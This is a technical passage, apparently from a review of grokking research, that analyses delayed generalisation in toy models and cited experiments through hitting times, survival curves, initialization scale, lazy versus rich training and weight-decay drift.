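The data constrain only $w_1$, so only the penalty moves $w_2$. This is a simpler version of what happened in Miller and colleagues' regression with two training points. We count the data as fitted when $w_1$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The model gets all test signs right once $|w_2|$ is below $w_1$, and until then a fitted model gets half of them right. G is the set of weights that fit the data and get all test signs right.

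With λ = 0.01 and a start at $(w_1, w_2) = (0, 10)$, $w_1$ passes 0.9 at about t = 2.4, when $w_2$ is still about 9.8. Test accuracy stays at 50% until about t = 231. With the same λ and a start at (0, 0.5), $|w_2|$ drops below $w_1$ at about t = 0.7, so the model generalises as soon as it fits. With λ = 0 and a start at (0, 10), $w_2$ stays at 10 and the model never generalises.

Now let $w_2(0)$ be random, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and keep λ = 0.01. Once $w_1$ has settled, the model has reached G by time T exactly when $|w_2(0)|$ is below $w_1(T)\,e^{\lambda T}$. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

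$$A_T(G) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1(T)\,e^{\lambda T}}{10}\right) - 1.$$

Raising the budget T from 100 to 300 raises the bound on $|w_2(0)|$ from 2.7 to 19.9 and the hitting probability from about 0.21 to about 0.95. So the same region looks fairly inaccessible or almost certain to be reached, depending on the budget.

If every run starts at $w_1 = 0$, G has volume zero under p₀ because no starting point fits the data, even though training with the penalty reaches G from every start. Drawing $w_1(0)$ from the same normal distribution as $w_2(0)$ avoids this and leaves the two hitting probabilities unchanged, because $w_1$ settles within a few units of time. G then makes up about 8% of the low-error set. On the straight line from the memorising solution (1, 10) to the true rule (1, 0), the error stays at zero and the penalty never rises, so there is also no barrier between them.

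| Case | Hitting time | Share of low-error volume | Barrier | Cosine towards (1, 0) at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01, start (0, 10) | 231 | 8% | 0 | 0.20 |
| λ = 0.01, start (0, 0.5) | 2.4 | 8% | 0 | 0.90 |
| λ = 0, start (0, 10) | never | 8% | 0 | 0.10 |

Volume and barrier are the same in every row, so neither can explain the differences in hitting time. The cosine puts the three cases in the right order, but it only drops from 0.20 to 0.10 between the run that generalises after a long delay and the run that never generalises. The other version of the early gradient, the initial rate at which the test loss falls, does worse. It is 2.0 in the top row and 1.0 in the other two, so it is the same for the run without a delay and the run that never generalises.

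A weak slope causes the delay here. After the first few units of time, the downhill direction points almost exactly at the true rule, but the speed is 0.1 and the distance is 10. Volume does predict the outcome when nothing moves the weights within the low-error set. With λ = 0 and random starts, training fits the data and leaves $w_2$ where it started, so the hitting probability levels off at about 8%, which is the volume share. A penalty of 0.01 is enough to raise this to 100%, given time.

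### Distributions of grokking time in solvable models

In a few models, one can derive the full distribution of hitting times. The main early example is *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024). It defines the grokking time as the time between reaching zero training error and reaching zero test error. Its grokking probability is the chance that training ends at zero test error, which is in effect the hitting probability with an unlimited budget. This includes runs that generalise without any noticeable delay.

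Their simplest model sorts numbers into two classes with a movable threshold b. The positive class lies above ε and thins out exponentially, and the negative class is its mirror image. Without a penalty, gradient flow takes b exponentially from its start towards x̄, the mean of all the training inputs. Let m be the smallest positive training example, and let b start above it. Training error vanishes when b falls below m, and test error vanishes when b falls below ε, so the grokking time is

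$$t_G = \ln\frac{m-\bar x}{\varepsilon-\bar x}.$$

The delay does not depend on the starting value of b, so all its randomness comes from the training set. Long delays occur when x̄ is just below ε. With ε = 1, x̄ = 0.7 and m = 1.1, the delay is 0.3. To get a clear plateau, Žunkovič and Ilievski had to move the training examples of both classes five units outwards, which raises m to 6.1 and the delay to 2.9. They note that a typical training set in this model shows no grokking.

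If x̄ is at or beyond ε in either direction, the model never generalises. With two training examples per class and no penalty, the grokking probability is

$$1-(1+2\varepsilon)\,e^{-4\varepsilon},$$

or about 64% for ε = 0.4 and 8% for ε = 0.04. Žunkovič and Ilievski divide their distribution of grokking times by this probability, so it covers only the training sets that succeed. For ε = 0.04 it leaves out 92% of them. Anyone who wants the hitting probability has to multiply back.

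The other model is close to the two-weight example, and here the randomness comes from the starting weights. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, with the centres at distance ε from the origin on opposite sides. With many training examples, the weight along the line between the centres settles quickly, at rate ε². The remaining weights shrink at the slower rate λ + 1/(D + 2), where the fraction comes from the scatter of the data. If those weights happen to start small, the model generalises during the fast stage, after a time that depends on the start. Otherwise it generalises during the slow stage, and the grokking time is

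$$t_G = \frac{1}{2\left(\lambda+\frac{1}{D+2}\right)}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon^4}{\varepsilon^4-1}.$$

The distribution therefore has two parts, a spread of fast times and a spike. For D = 5, ε = 2 and λ = 0.01, about 5% of starts fall in the spread and the other 95% all have a grokking time of 0.21. The average of such a distribution may match the grokking time of very few runs.

The slow grokking time doesn't depend on the starting weights in the ball model, although they determined the outcome in the two-weight model, because the training data differ. In the ball model the training inputs vary in every dimension, so the slowly shrinking weights also delay the fit to the training set. Larger starting weights therefore delay $E_1$ and $E_2$ equally and don't change the gap between them. In the two-weight model the training inputs have no second component, so $w_2$ doesn't affect $E_1$, and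 the whole effect of the starting weights appears in the gap.

Žunkovič and Ilievski don't expect the ball model to be accurate in real experiments, partly because it assumes a very large training set. They compared its predictions with a linear classifier that learned rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each output cell depends on three neighbouring input cells. The classifier worked on fixed random features, and its starting weights varied between runs. In most cases the distribution of grokking times had two peaks, as predicted. But stronger weight decay often lengthened the grokking time, whereas the ball model predicts that it shortens the longer times. They attribute this to correlations between features, which mix the fast and slow directions. They kept only random features that gave zero final test error, so these distributions too are conditional on eventual success.

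### What varies between runs

The same symbol, P, therefore refers to randomness over training sets in one model and over starting weights in the other. Experiments also differ in which of these they vary. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 networks for each combination of modulus and training fraction, all on one fixed split of the table. The spread of their results therefore reflects only starting weights and optimisation. This suits a claim about accessibility for a given dataset, but another split could shift all 50 runs together. Pairing each split with each seed separates the two sources of randomness. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) did this in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, using five splits and five seeds for every model.

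Even the split and the seed together may not fix the outcome. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned a transformer with only 11,856 weights on modular arithmetic and counted a run as successful if held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. Changing the number of processor threads reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, even though it alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. The overall success rate showed no detectable change. For such a network, the hitting probability is stable even though whether training can reach the region from a given start is not. Ootani therefore argues for reporting rates over many runs, and estimates that with ten runs the 95% interval extends roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either side of the measured rate.

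### Runs that never generalise

If a run hasn't generalised when training stops, its hitting time is censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds the training budget. In the two-weight model started at (0, 10), the runs with λ = 0.01 and λ = 0 both have 50% test accuracy at t = 200. The λ = 0.01 run is about to generalise and the λ = 0 run never will, but we can't distinguish them by their test accuracy up to that point.

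Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who outlive a study, handles this with the survival curve

$$S(t) = P(\tau_G > t) = 1 - A_t(G).$$

When all runs have the same budget, the estimate of S(t) is the fraction that have not generalised by time t. When budgets differ, the Kaplan–Meier estimate takes the fraction of ongoing runs that do not generalise at each step where at least one does, and multiplies these fractions together. Suppose one of ten runs generalises at step 10,000, three stop at 20,000 without generalising, and another generalises at 30,000. The curve falls to 0.9, then to 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, because six runs were still going just before the last event. The method assumes that when a run stops is unrelated to how close it was to generalising, and it cannot estimate S(t) beyond the longest budget.

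Leaving out the censored runs can be badly misleading. Hampton and colleagues trained a plain one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for 50,000 epochs, and 8 of 25 runs passed 95% test accuracy. The average time among those eight was 37,350 epochs. A reader might take that for the typical delay, although two thirds of the runs took longer than 50,000. Hampton and colleagues therefore also report the restricted mean, which counts every unfinished run at the full budget:

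$$E[\min(\tau_G, T)] = \int_0^T S(t)\,dt.$$

The restricted mean here is 45,952 epochs, and the true mean must be higher. Using the restricted mean instead of the mean over successful runs can reverse a comparison. Two of the modified networks differed only in how strongly they scaled their output scores. With one scaling, nine of ten runs succeeded, after 911 epochs on average, and with the other, all ten succeeded, after 1,240. The first network looks faster by that measure, but its restricted mean is 5,820 epochs, compared with 1,240 for the second. The ranking also depends on the epoch limit. With a limit of 4,000, the one failed run would have counted for less, and the restricted means would have been about 1,220 and 1,240, putting the first network slightly ahead. Plotting both networks' survival curves avoids having to choose between the two averages.

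Their runs also show two limits of the hitting time. They tested accuracy every 200 epochs, so each crossing is known only to within that interval, which is negligible for a delay of 37,350 epochs but not for one of 911. Networks can also leave G after reaching it. With two layers, all 25 plain networks passed 95%, but 22 later fell back to or below it at least once, and 23 were above it at the end. If the question is whether training settles in the region, the time after which accuracy stays above the threshold is a better outcome to measure.

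Censoring matters for fitted laws too. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks under 384 combinations of settings for up to 150,000 steps. Of these, 28 diverged, 297 grokked and 59 fitted neither description. His main formula, a power law for the time to generalise, uses only the 297. This removes the slowest runs, which probably makes the settings that slow training down look less harmful than they are. As a check, he fitted a Weibull survival model to all 356 completed runs,

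$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-(t/s)^k\right],$$

where s sets the time scale, and found effects in the same directions. The estimated k was 1.4. A value above 1 means that the longer a run has gone without generalising, the likelier it is to do so in the next step.

Kataria reads this as a sign that the transition speeds itself up once it has begun, but the two-weight model shows why that doesn't follow. In that model, $w_2$ shrinks by the same 1% per unit of time in every run, with no acceleration. Yet the chance that a run that has not generalised will do so in the next unit of time rises from about 0.3% at t = 100 to nearly 5% at t = 300, because $w_2$ has had longer to shrink. Very different behaviour within individual runs can produce the same survival curve across many runs.

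Some experiments select runs by outcome. For one of its tasks, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 508 runs and kept the 24 that had a long plateau, a clear transition and high final accuracy. That is sensible for studying what happens inside a run that groks, but the 24 runs can't be used to estimate how often training reaches the generalising region. The fraction kept, 24 out of 508, isn't that rate because the screening would also have excluded any run that generalised at once.

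## How the starting weights change what can be reached

Miller and colleagues changed the delay by changing only the starting point, both in starts A to C and in their Bayesian network. But most of the evidence comes from ordinary networks, where researchers multiply the usual starting weights by a factor α.

Researchers have to vary the norm of the starting weights deliberately, because a new random seed changes the direction of the weight vector but barely changes its norm. If the d weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, the relative spread of the norm is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 0.1% for 400,000 weights.

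### Weight norm and the Goldilocks zone

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues reduced the landscape to one dimension. For each weight norm w, they looked for the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss,

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert = w} L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

and plotted the training and test loss at θ*(w) against w. To find θ*(w), they trained as usual but rescaled the weights to norm w after every step.

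In Liu and colleagues' simplest task, one small network learned to imitate another that had the same architecture and standard starting weights. As the weight norm w increased, the training loss fell until w reached about the standard starting norm, then stayed near zero, forming the L shape. The test loss was lowest near the same norm and rose on both sides, forming the U. The norms around the bottom of the U correspond to a spherical shell that they call the Goldilocks zone, a term from Fort and Scherlis.

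If the weights start far outside the shell, the network quickly fits the training data with weights near the start, and then only weight decay or other regularisation moves the weights inwards. In the imitation task, a network started at α = 2 grokked with weak weight decay and did not generalise without it. With α = 0.5, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay tested.

They then enlarged the starting weights on three tasks that don't normally show grokking, and also cut the training sets:

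| Task | Training examples | α | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | above 1, and 9 in one series | Test accuracy rose long after the fit |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 | Fit within 100 steps, generalisation from about step 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

The film-review comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting scale, because the run with α = 6 used a weight decay of 1 and the run with the standard start used none. In the molecule runs, the starting scale was the only difference. Neither run used weight decay, so something else must have led the network to generalise. The digit result may be sensitive to details of the set-up. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used 1,000 images and a network of the same size, and found that training and test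 accuracy rose together at both the standard and a larger starting scale.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) made a better-controlled comparison, varying only the scale of the starting weights and keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same. As the scale rose, the networks moved smoothly from steady learning to grokking. By the paper's definition, grokking began at about 3 times the usual scale on a task from the physics of magnets and at about 0.4 times on modular addition. The threshold for modular addition is below the usual scale, which is consistent with networks grokking on that task from their usual starting weights.

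Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the network represents the numbers. With a random representation, the network has to learn roughly p² separate cases, and with a good one only about p. A weight norm that suits the random representation is then too large for the good one. In their transformer, the norm rose above its starting value during memorisation and later fell below it. The memorising solution was therefore farther out than the start, which doesn't fit the geometry in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026). In that geometry, random starts lie on an outer shell, memorising solutions on a shell inside it, and generalising solutions in the core.

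Liu and colleagues also trained the transformer with its norm fixed at 0.8 times the standard starting value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. Fixing the norm both made the starting weights smaller and stopped the norm from rising during memorisation, so we can't tell from this experiment which change removed the delay. Generalisation also doesn't require one particular norm. Truong and colleagues fixed the norm after memorisation at values from 0.85 to 1.3 times its usual level at grokking, and the networks still generalised, though at different times.

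On the flat part of the L, many weight vectors of the same norm have almost zero training loss, so θ*(w) depends on which of them the optimiser finds. A high test loss on the U curve therefore means that the optimiser found a poor solution at that norm, and other solutions with the same norm may generalise well.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) make a stronger objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Many common networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by $c^L$ for some fixed L. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. The set of available classifiers therefore can't explain why some norms are better than others, and the explanation has to come from the training dynamics.

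### Lazy and rich training

Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network behaves approximately like a linear model:

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \nabla f(\theta_0, x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input x. Its features are the gradients at the start, and they determine the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(\theta_0, x)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_0, x').$$

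The kernel K measures how strongly a small training step on x' changes the output on x. While the approximation holds, K stays the same and training is lazy. Once the weights move far enough to change the gradients, the network learns new features and training is rich.

A model with four weights shows how the starting scale decides between them. It is a small case of the diagonal linear networks that Lyu and colleagues study, and it computes

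$$f(x) = (u_1^2 - v_1^2)\,x_1 + (u_2^2 - v_2^2)\,x_2.$$

Call the two brackets $c_1$ and $c_2$. The right answer is always $x_1$, so the true rule has $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$. The only training example is x = (2, 1) with answer 2, which any pair with $2c_1 + c_2 = 2$ fits. All four weights start at α, so the first output is zero. Gradient flow on half the squared error, without a penalty, gives:

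| α | $c_1$, $c_2$ after fitting | Time to reach 95% of the answer | Distance from the start to the true rule | Distance from the start to (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.0007 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.08 |

The distances are to the nearest weights that give those values of $c_1$ and $c_2$.

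At α = 10, no weight has to change by more than about 0.2% to fit the example. The gradients barely change, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ grow in the same 2 to 1 ratio as the inputs, and the model ends at the lazy solution (0.8, 0.4). On the new input (0, 1), it outputs 0.4 instead of 0. At α = 0.01, the weights have to grow a lot. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. The larger input gives $u_1$ a lead, and the model ends close to the true rule.

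Distance is a poor measure of accessibility here. The large start is 0.035 away from the generalising solution, whose weights compute the true rule exactly, and the small start is 28 times as far away. But following the gradient from the large start leads to the lazy solution, which is slightly closer.

### Changing the output scale and the match with the target

Besides using large starting weights, one can make training lazy by widening the network, shrinking the target values or multiplying the output by a large factor. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues mostly used the output factor, which let them vary laziness without changing the norm of the starting weights.

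Their main task is to learn a quadratic function of D inputs, $y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, with a two-layer network,

$$f(x) = \frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2.$$

The output factor a controls how lazy training is, and ε controls how well the initial kernel suits quadratic functions. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while one that learns features can do so with closer to D. When the number of examples is between these two, the network can fit the data with its initial features but has to learn better ones to generalise.

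Larger values of a lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. Small values removed the delay, and very large values led to poor test performance even at the end. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the initial output from the network's predictions and divided the learning rate by a² so that the output changed at the same initial rate for every a. The longer delays therefore did not come simply from faster fitting at the start.

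Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel a worse match for the target, also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss because the network had to learn better features. In another experiment, the labels were functions ranked from easiest to hardest for the initial kernel to learn. The network generalised at once on the 1st function, grokked on the 70th, and did not generalise on the 100th.

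These networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and their weight norm rose. The same happened in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* also reports a rising norm during generalisation, in a network with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The shell picture requires the generalising solution to have a smaller norm than the memorising one, but these results show that it doesn't always. In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay affects the delay but not whether grokking occurs.

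Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay that *Omnigrok* had produced on handwritten digits by lowering the output factor without changing the starting norm. In two-layer networks, the output factor times the square of the starting scale determined how lazy training was. *Position* (2025), a position paper, expresses the same idea as a ratio between weights and targets, and attributes grokking to starting with too high a ratio. The output scale also matters later in training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) kept the norm fixed and rescaled only the outputs, which shifted the delay under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.

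Lowering the output factor also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. But under AdamW, that network grokked even though its loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the shift from lazy to rich training a sufficient mechanism for grokking but not a necessary one.

### A proof of a sharp late transition

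Lyu and colleagues prove that a lazy phase can last for a long time and end relatively suddenly. They assume that:

- the network is homogeneous and its output is a smooth function of the weights;
- training starts from $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero for every input;
- training is gradient flow on the loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and λ is positive but shrinks like a power of 1/α as α grows;
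- the linear model at the start can separate the two training classes or, for regression, its features for the training examples are linearly independent.

Now let α grow without limit, and choose any constant c between 0 and 1. At time

$$\frac{(1-c)\ln\alpha}{\lambda},$$

the network gives the same predictions as the NTK model that fits the data with the smallest weights. In classification, this holds up to an overall scale. By time $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$, the weights have come close to a candidate for the smallest weights with which the full network can fit the data. It is only a candidate, because the proof shows that it satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a minimum (the KKT conditions), and a poor local solution can satisfy them too.

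The weight norm determines the time scale. During the lazy phase, weight decay shrinks the weights to roughly $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$ and hardly changes their direction. While the norm is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data. At $t = \ln\alpha/\lambda$, the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to 1, and fitting the data requires a substantial change of direction.

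In the four-weight model, weight decay shrinks the products $u_1v_1$ and $u_2v_2$ as $\alpha^2e^{-2\lambda t}$, whatever the data. Once the model fits the data, it therefore has almost the same $c_1$ and $c_2$ as a model that started at $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ and trained without weight decay. For α = 10 and λ = 0.01, training moves down the rows of the table, and $c_2$ is about 0.39 at t = 230, 0.10 at t = 461 and 0.01 at t = 691. If α were $10^{10}$, $c_2$ would not fall to about 0.39 until t = 2,303, but the fall from there to 0.10 would again take 230. So when α is very large, the transition is short compared with the wait before it, but when α is moderate, it may not look sharp. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds a transition time of the same form in regression, about $2\ln\alpha/\lambda$.

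In one test of the theory, a model had to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The lazy solution memorises the known entries and puts zero almost everywhere else. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss fell only after about a million steps. The formula gives ln 10 divided by 0.00001, or about 230,000 steps, so it is only a rough guide at this scale.

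Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. The transition in test accuracy came later and later as they raised α from 1 to 100. They initialized the output layer to zero because very large initial outputs would otherwise have made training unstable.

The theorem gives the order in which the network reaches the solutions, but not which one generalises. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues chose the data so that the lazy solution was the one that generalised. Test accuracy first reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay led the network away from the generalising solution, so simpler solutions, as measured by weight norm, did not generalise better here.

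### Starting with useful features

The experiments above mostly change the scale of the starting weights or of the output. For the quadratic task, Kumar and colleagues also changed the direction of the starting weights by adding part of the precalculated solution to the random values. Even a small addition removed the early rise in test loss.

Changing the direction of the starting weights helps only if the change is relevant to the task. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), shifting the starting weights from between −0.2 and 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.8, so that all were positive, delayed the rise in both training and test accuracy. A much larger shift left test accuracy far lower. However, the first shift also made the norm of the weights about five times as large, so the experiment didn't test direction alone.

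In most practical cases, nobody knows the solution in advance, so Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, get useful starting features from a smaller network. They first train this network on the same data until it generalises at least partly. They then write the large network's embedding (the list of numbers it uses to represent each input symbol) as a product of two matrices, A·B. They start A at the small network's embedding and B at random values, and train everything.

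On modular addition and multiplication, this nearly removed the sharp late transition. For an eight-layer transformer, training both networks took about 74 seconds of computing time, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and starting scale separately for each method, so they compared the best runs of each rather than runs that differed only in their starting weights. Writing the embedding as A·B also restricts it, which changes the loss landscape as well as the starting point.

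Xu and colleagues took embeddings from the small network at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000. The large network generalised well and with little delay only if the small network had already grokked when the embeddings were taken. A network therefore still has to be trained until it finds the general features, but it can be a small one that takes less compute. They estimate that the small network needed about 2,000 epochs and the transformer another 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for the transformer trained from scratch.

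The mathematical analysis covers one task, in which the answer is the product of two inputs that are each 1 or −1, and another 79,998 inputs are noise of size 0.05. The noise part of an input vector is about ten times as long as the relevant part. With 400 training examples, a wide network fitted the data by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80. A network with three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy on this task, but it learned three of the four directions that matter. If a wide network receives only the outputs of those three directions, with high probability it fits the training data and classifies nearly all new examples correctly after one training step.

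This transfer supplies the relevant features and also removes nearly all the noise that the wide network could have used to tell the training examples apart and memorise them. It reverses the concealment that Miller and colleagues used to lengthen the delay, so generalisation may be faster partly because memorisation is harder.

Xu and colleagues also question how far lazy training explains grokking. On modular addition, they compared four fixed ways of representing the numbers. With a separate, unrelated code for each number, or with embeddings from an OpenAI language model, the network grokked. With binary digits, or with the sine and cosine waves that suit modular addition, it generalised while fitting the data. The NTK changed over time in a similar way in all four cases, so late changes in the kernel can't explain why only two of them led to grokking. How well the features match the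 task, the other factor in Kumar and colleagues' account, can explain the difference.

They also report that grokking persisted after they tuned the starting scale. But their search chose the settings that reached 90% validation accuracy soonest, not those with the smallest gap between fitting and generalisation. Such settings can make both happen quickly and still leave a clear gap between them.

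### Whether generalisation comes sooner or memorisation later

Smaller starting weights can close the grokking gap by bringing generalisation forward, by delaying the fit to the training data, or both. Both happen in the four-weight model. Lowering α from 10 to 0.01 makes fitting about a thousand times slower, but the fitted model then nearly matches the true rule. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* likewise finds that smaller starting weights generalise better in sparse regression, where only a few inputs matter, but converge more slowly. Miller and colleagues' networks also fitted more slowly from smaller starting weights.

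The evidence mainly suggests that larger starting weights delay generalisation. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, the lazy solution fits the data early, and the network takes longer to leave it when the initial weight scale α is larger. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) suggests that this delay occurs because large starting weights make the early gradients that reach the features mostly noise. The network then has to rely on a clearer signal that appears later and depends on weight decay.

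Changing the starting scale affects which part of the low-error set training enters first, and whether anything then moves the weights on from there. It does not enlarge or move the generalising region. Embedding transfer is different because it gives the network features from the general solution and, in the task with 79,998 noise inputs, also removes most of its means of memorising.

Researchers have to report $E_1$ and $E_2$ at each starting scale to separate the two effects. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured memorisation and generalisation times separately at 0.5, 1 and 2 times its reference scale, for five primes. It used these times to predict the model size at which grokking begins, but only 5 of the 15 prime-scale combinations yielded both a prediction and an observed value.

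## How a complexity penalty moves the weights, and how long it takes

Once a model has fitted its training data, the gradient of the error is almost zero, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. When weight decay shrinks the weights enough to worsen the fit, the error gradient grows again and opposes it. The two effects cancel in the directions that affect the training error, so the weights drift along the low-error set towards points with a smaller norm.

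### Drift along the low-error set

In the two-weight model, the drift followed a straight line, but low-error sets are usually curved. Take a model that computes f(x) = uvx, with training data that require uv = 1. Every point on this hyperbola fits. Under gradient flow, the error gradient leaves u² − v² unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. If the weights start at (4, 0.25) and λ = 0.01, they move as follows:

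| Time | u | v | u² + v² | u² + v² with weight decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 16.06 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.94 | 2.17 |
| 200 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.02 | 0.29 |

At first, the norm falls almost as fast as it would under weight decay alone. But the smallest squared norm on the hyperbola is 2, and the error gradient keeps the weights' squared norm from falling noticeably below that.

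All points on this hyperbola compute the same function, so the model's test predictions don't change during the drift. A falling norm improves generalisation only if the low-error set contains better solutions at smaller norms.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that a broad class of models drifts in this way when weight decay is weak. They study gradient flow on the error plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and let λ go to zero. Over any fixed period, the weights follow the path they would take without the penalty. That path ends on a surface M where the error gradient vanishes. After a time of order 1/λ, a slow phase becomes visible. With time measured as s = λt, the weights then follow

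$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -P_\theta\,\theta,$$

where $P_\theta$ keeps only the part of the vector θ that is tangent to M. This is the steepest way to reduce the norm without leaving M. In the limit, λ affects the speed but not the route, so halving it doubles the time. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves a similar result for gradient descent with a small learning rate and small weight decay.

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues supports two premises of the accessibility hypothesis, that there is a path along which the loss never rises and that a penalty slowly moves the model along it. It doesn't guarantee that the path leads to a generalising solution. The drift stays on one connected surface and can stop at a minimum of the norm that is only local. The proof makes no assumptions about test data, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself imply any improvement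 in test loss.

The theorem also requires the weights to stay bounded without a penalty. This excludes cross-entropy loss once a network can separate its training classes, because larger weights then always lower the loss. Many of the modular-addition experiments use cross-entropy, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose weight decay acts alone after memorisation. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. If V is the squared norm, then after n steps

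$$V_n = (1-\eta\lambda)^{2n}\,V_{\text{mem}} \approx e^{-2\eta\lambda n}\,V_{\text{mem}}.$$

If the network generalises when V has fallen to $V_{\text{post}}$, the delay is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}} = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert}.$$

Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the norm per step, so the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the norm shrinks. With ηλ = 0.001, it takes about 1,100 steps to reduce the norm to a third and about 2,200 to reduce it to a ninth.

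In March 2026, Truong and colleagues published this relation as the Norm-Separation Delay Law:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right).$$

Θ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. The rate γ is ηλ for plain stochastic gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW. They also argue that, under their assumptions, a delay requires the norm to be larger at memorisation than after generalisation. Their parity runs are consistent with this, since the squared norm ended at 1.6 to 2.0 times its value at memorisation and there was no delay.

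They tested the law in 293 runs on addition, multiplication and parity, and report good fits for its three main predictions:

| Prediction | Values tested | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time is inversely proportional to weight decay | λ from 0.1 to 1 | R² = 0.97 |
| Time is inversely proportional to the learning rate | η from 0.0001 to 0.002 | R² = 0.92 |
| Delay grows with the logarithm of the norm ratio | Seven moduli from 53 to 127 | Correlation of 0.91 |

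The weight-decay results support the law best. The table below compares the delays that Truong and colleagues observed with the delays that free shrinkage would give for their measured norms. The calculated delays use the rate 2ηλ and no fitted constants.

| λ | Observed delay | Delay under free shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,130 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,190 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 990 | 1,140 |

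The formula is within about 20% each time, but underestimates the delay at weak decay and overestimates it at strong decay. No network generalised at λ = 0.001 or 0.01, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, the same sevenfold fall in squared norm as at λ = 0.1 would take about 97,000 steps, so the runs were probably too short to test the law.

At λ = 2, three of ten networks generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average. Their squared norm was about 600 both at memorisation and after generalisation, so shrinkage should have caused almost no delay between the two. Either these networks also memorised very late, or something other than shrinkage delayed generalisation.

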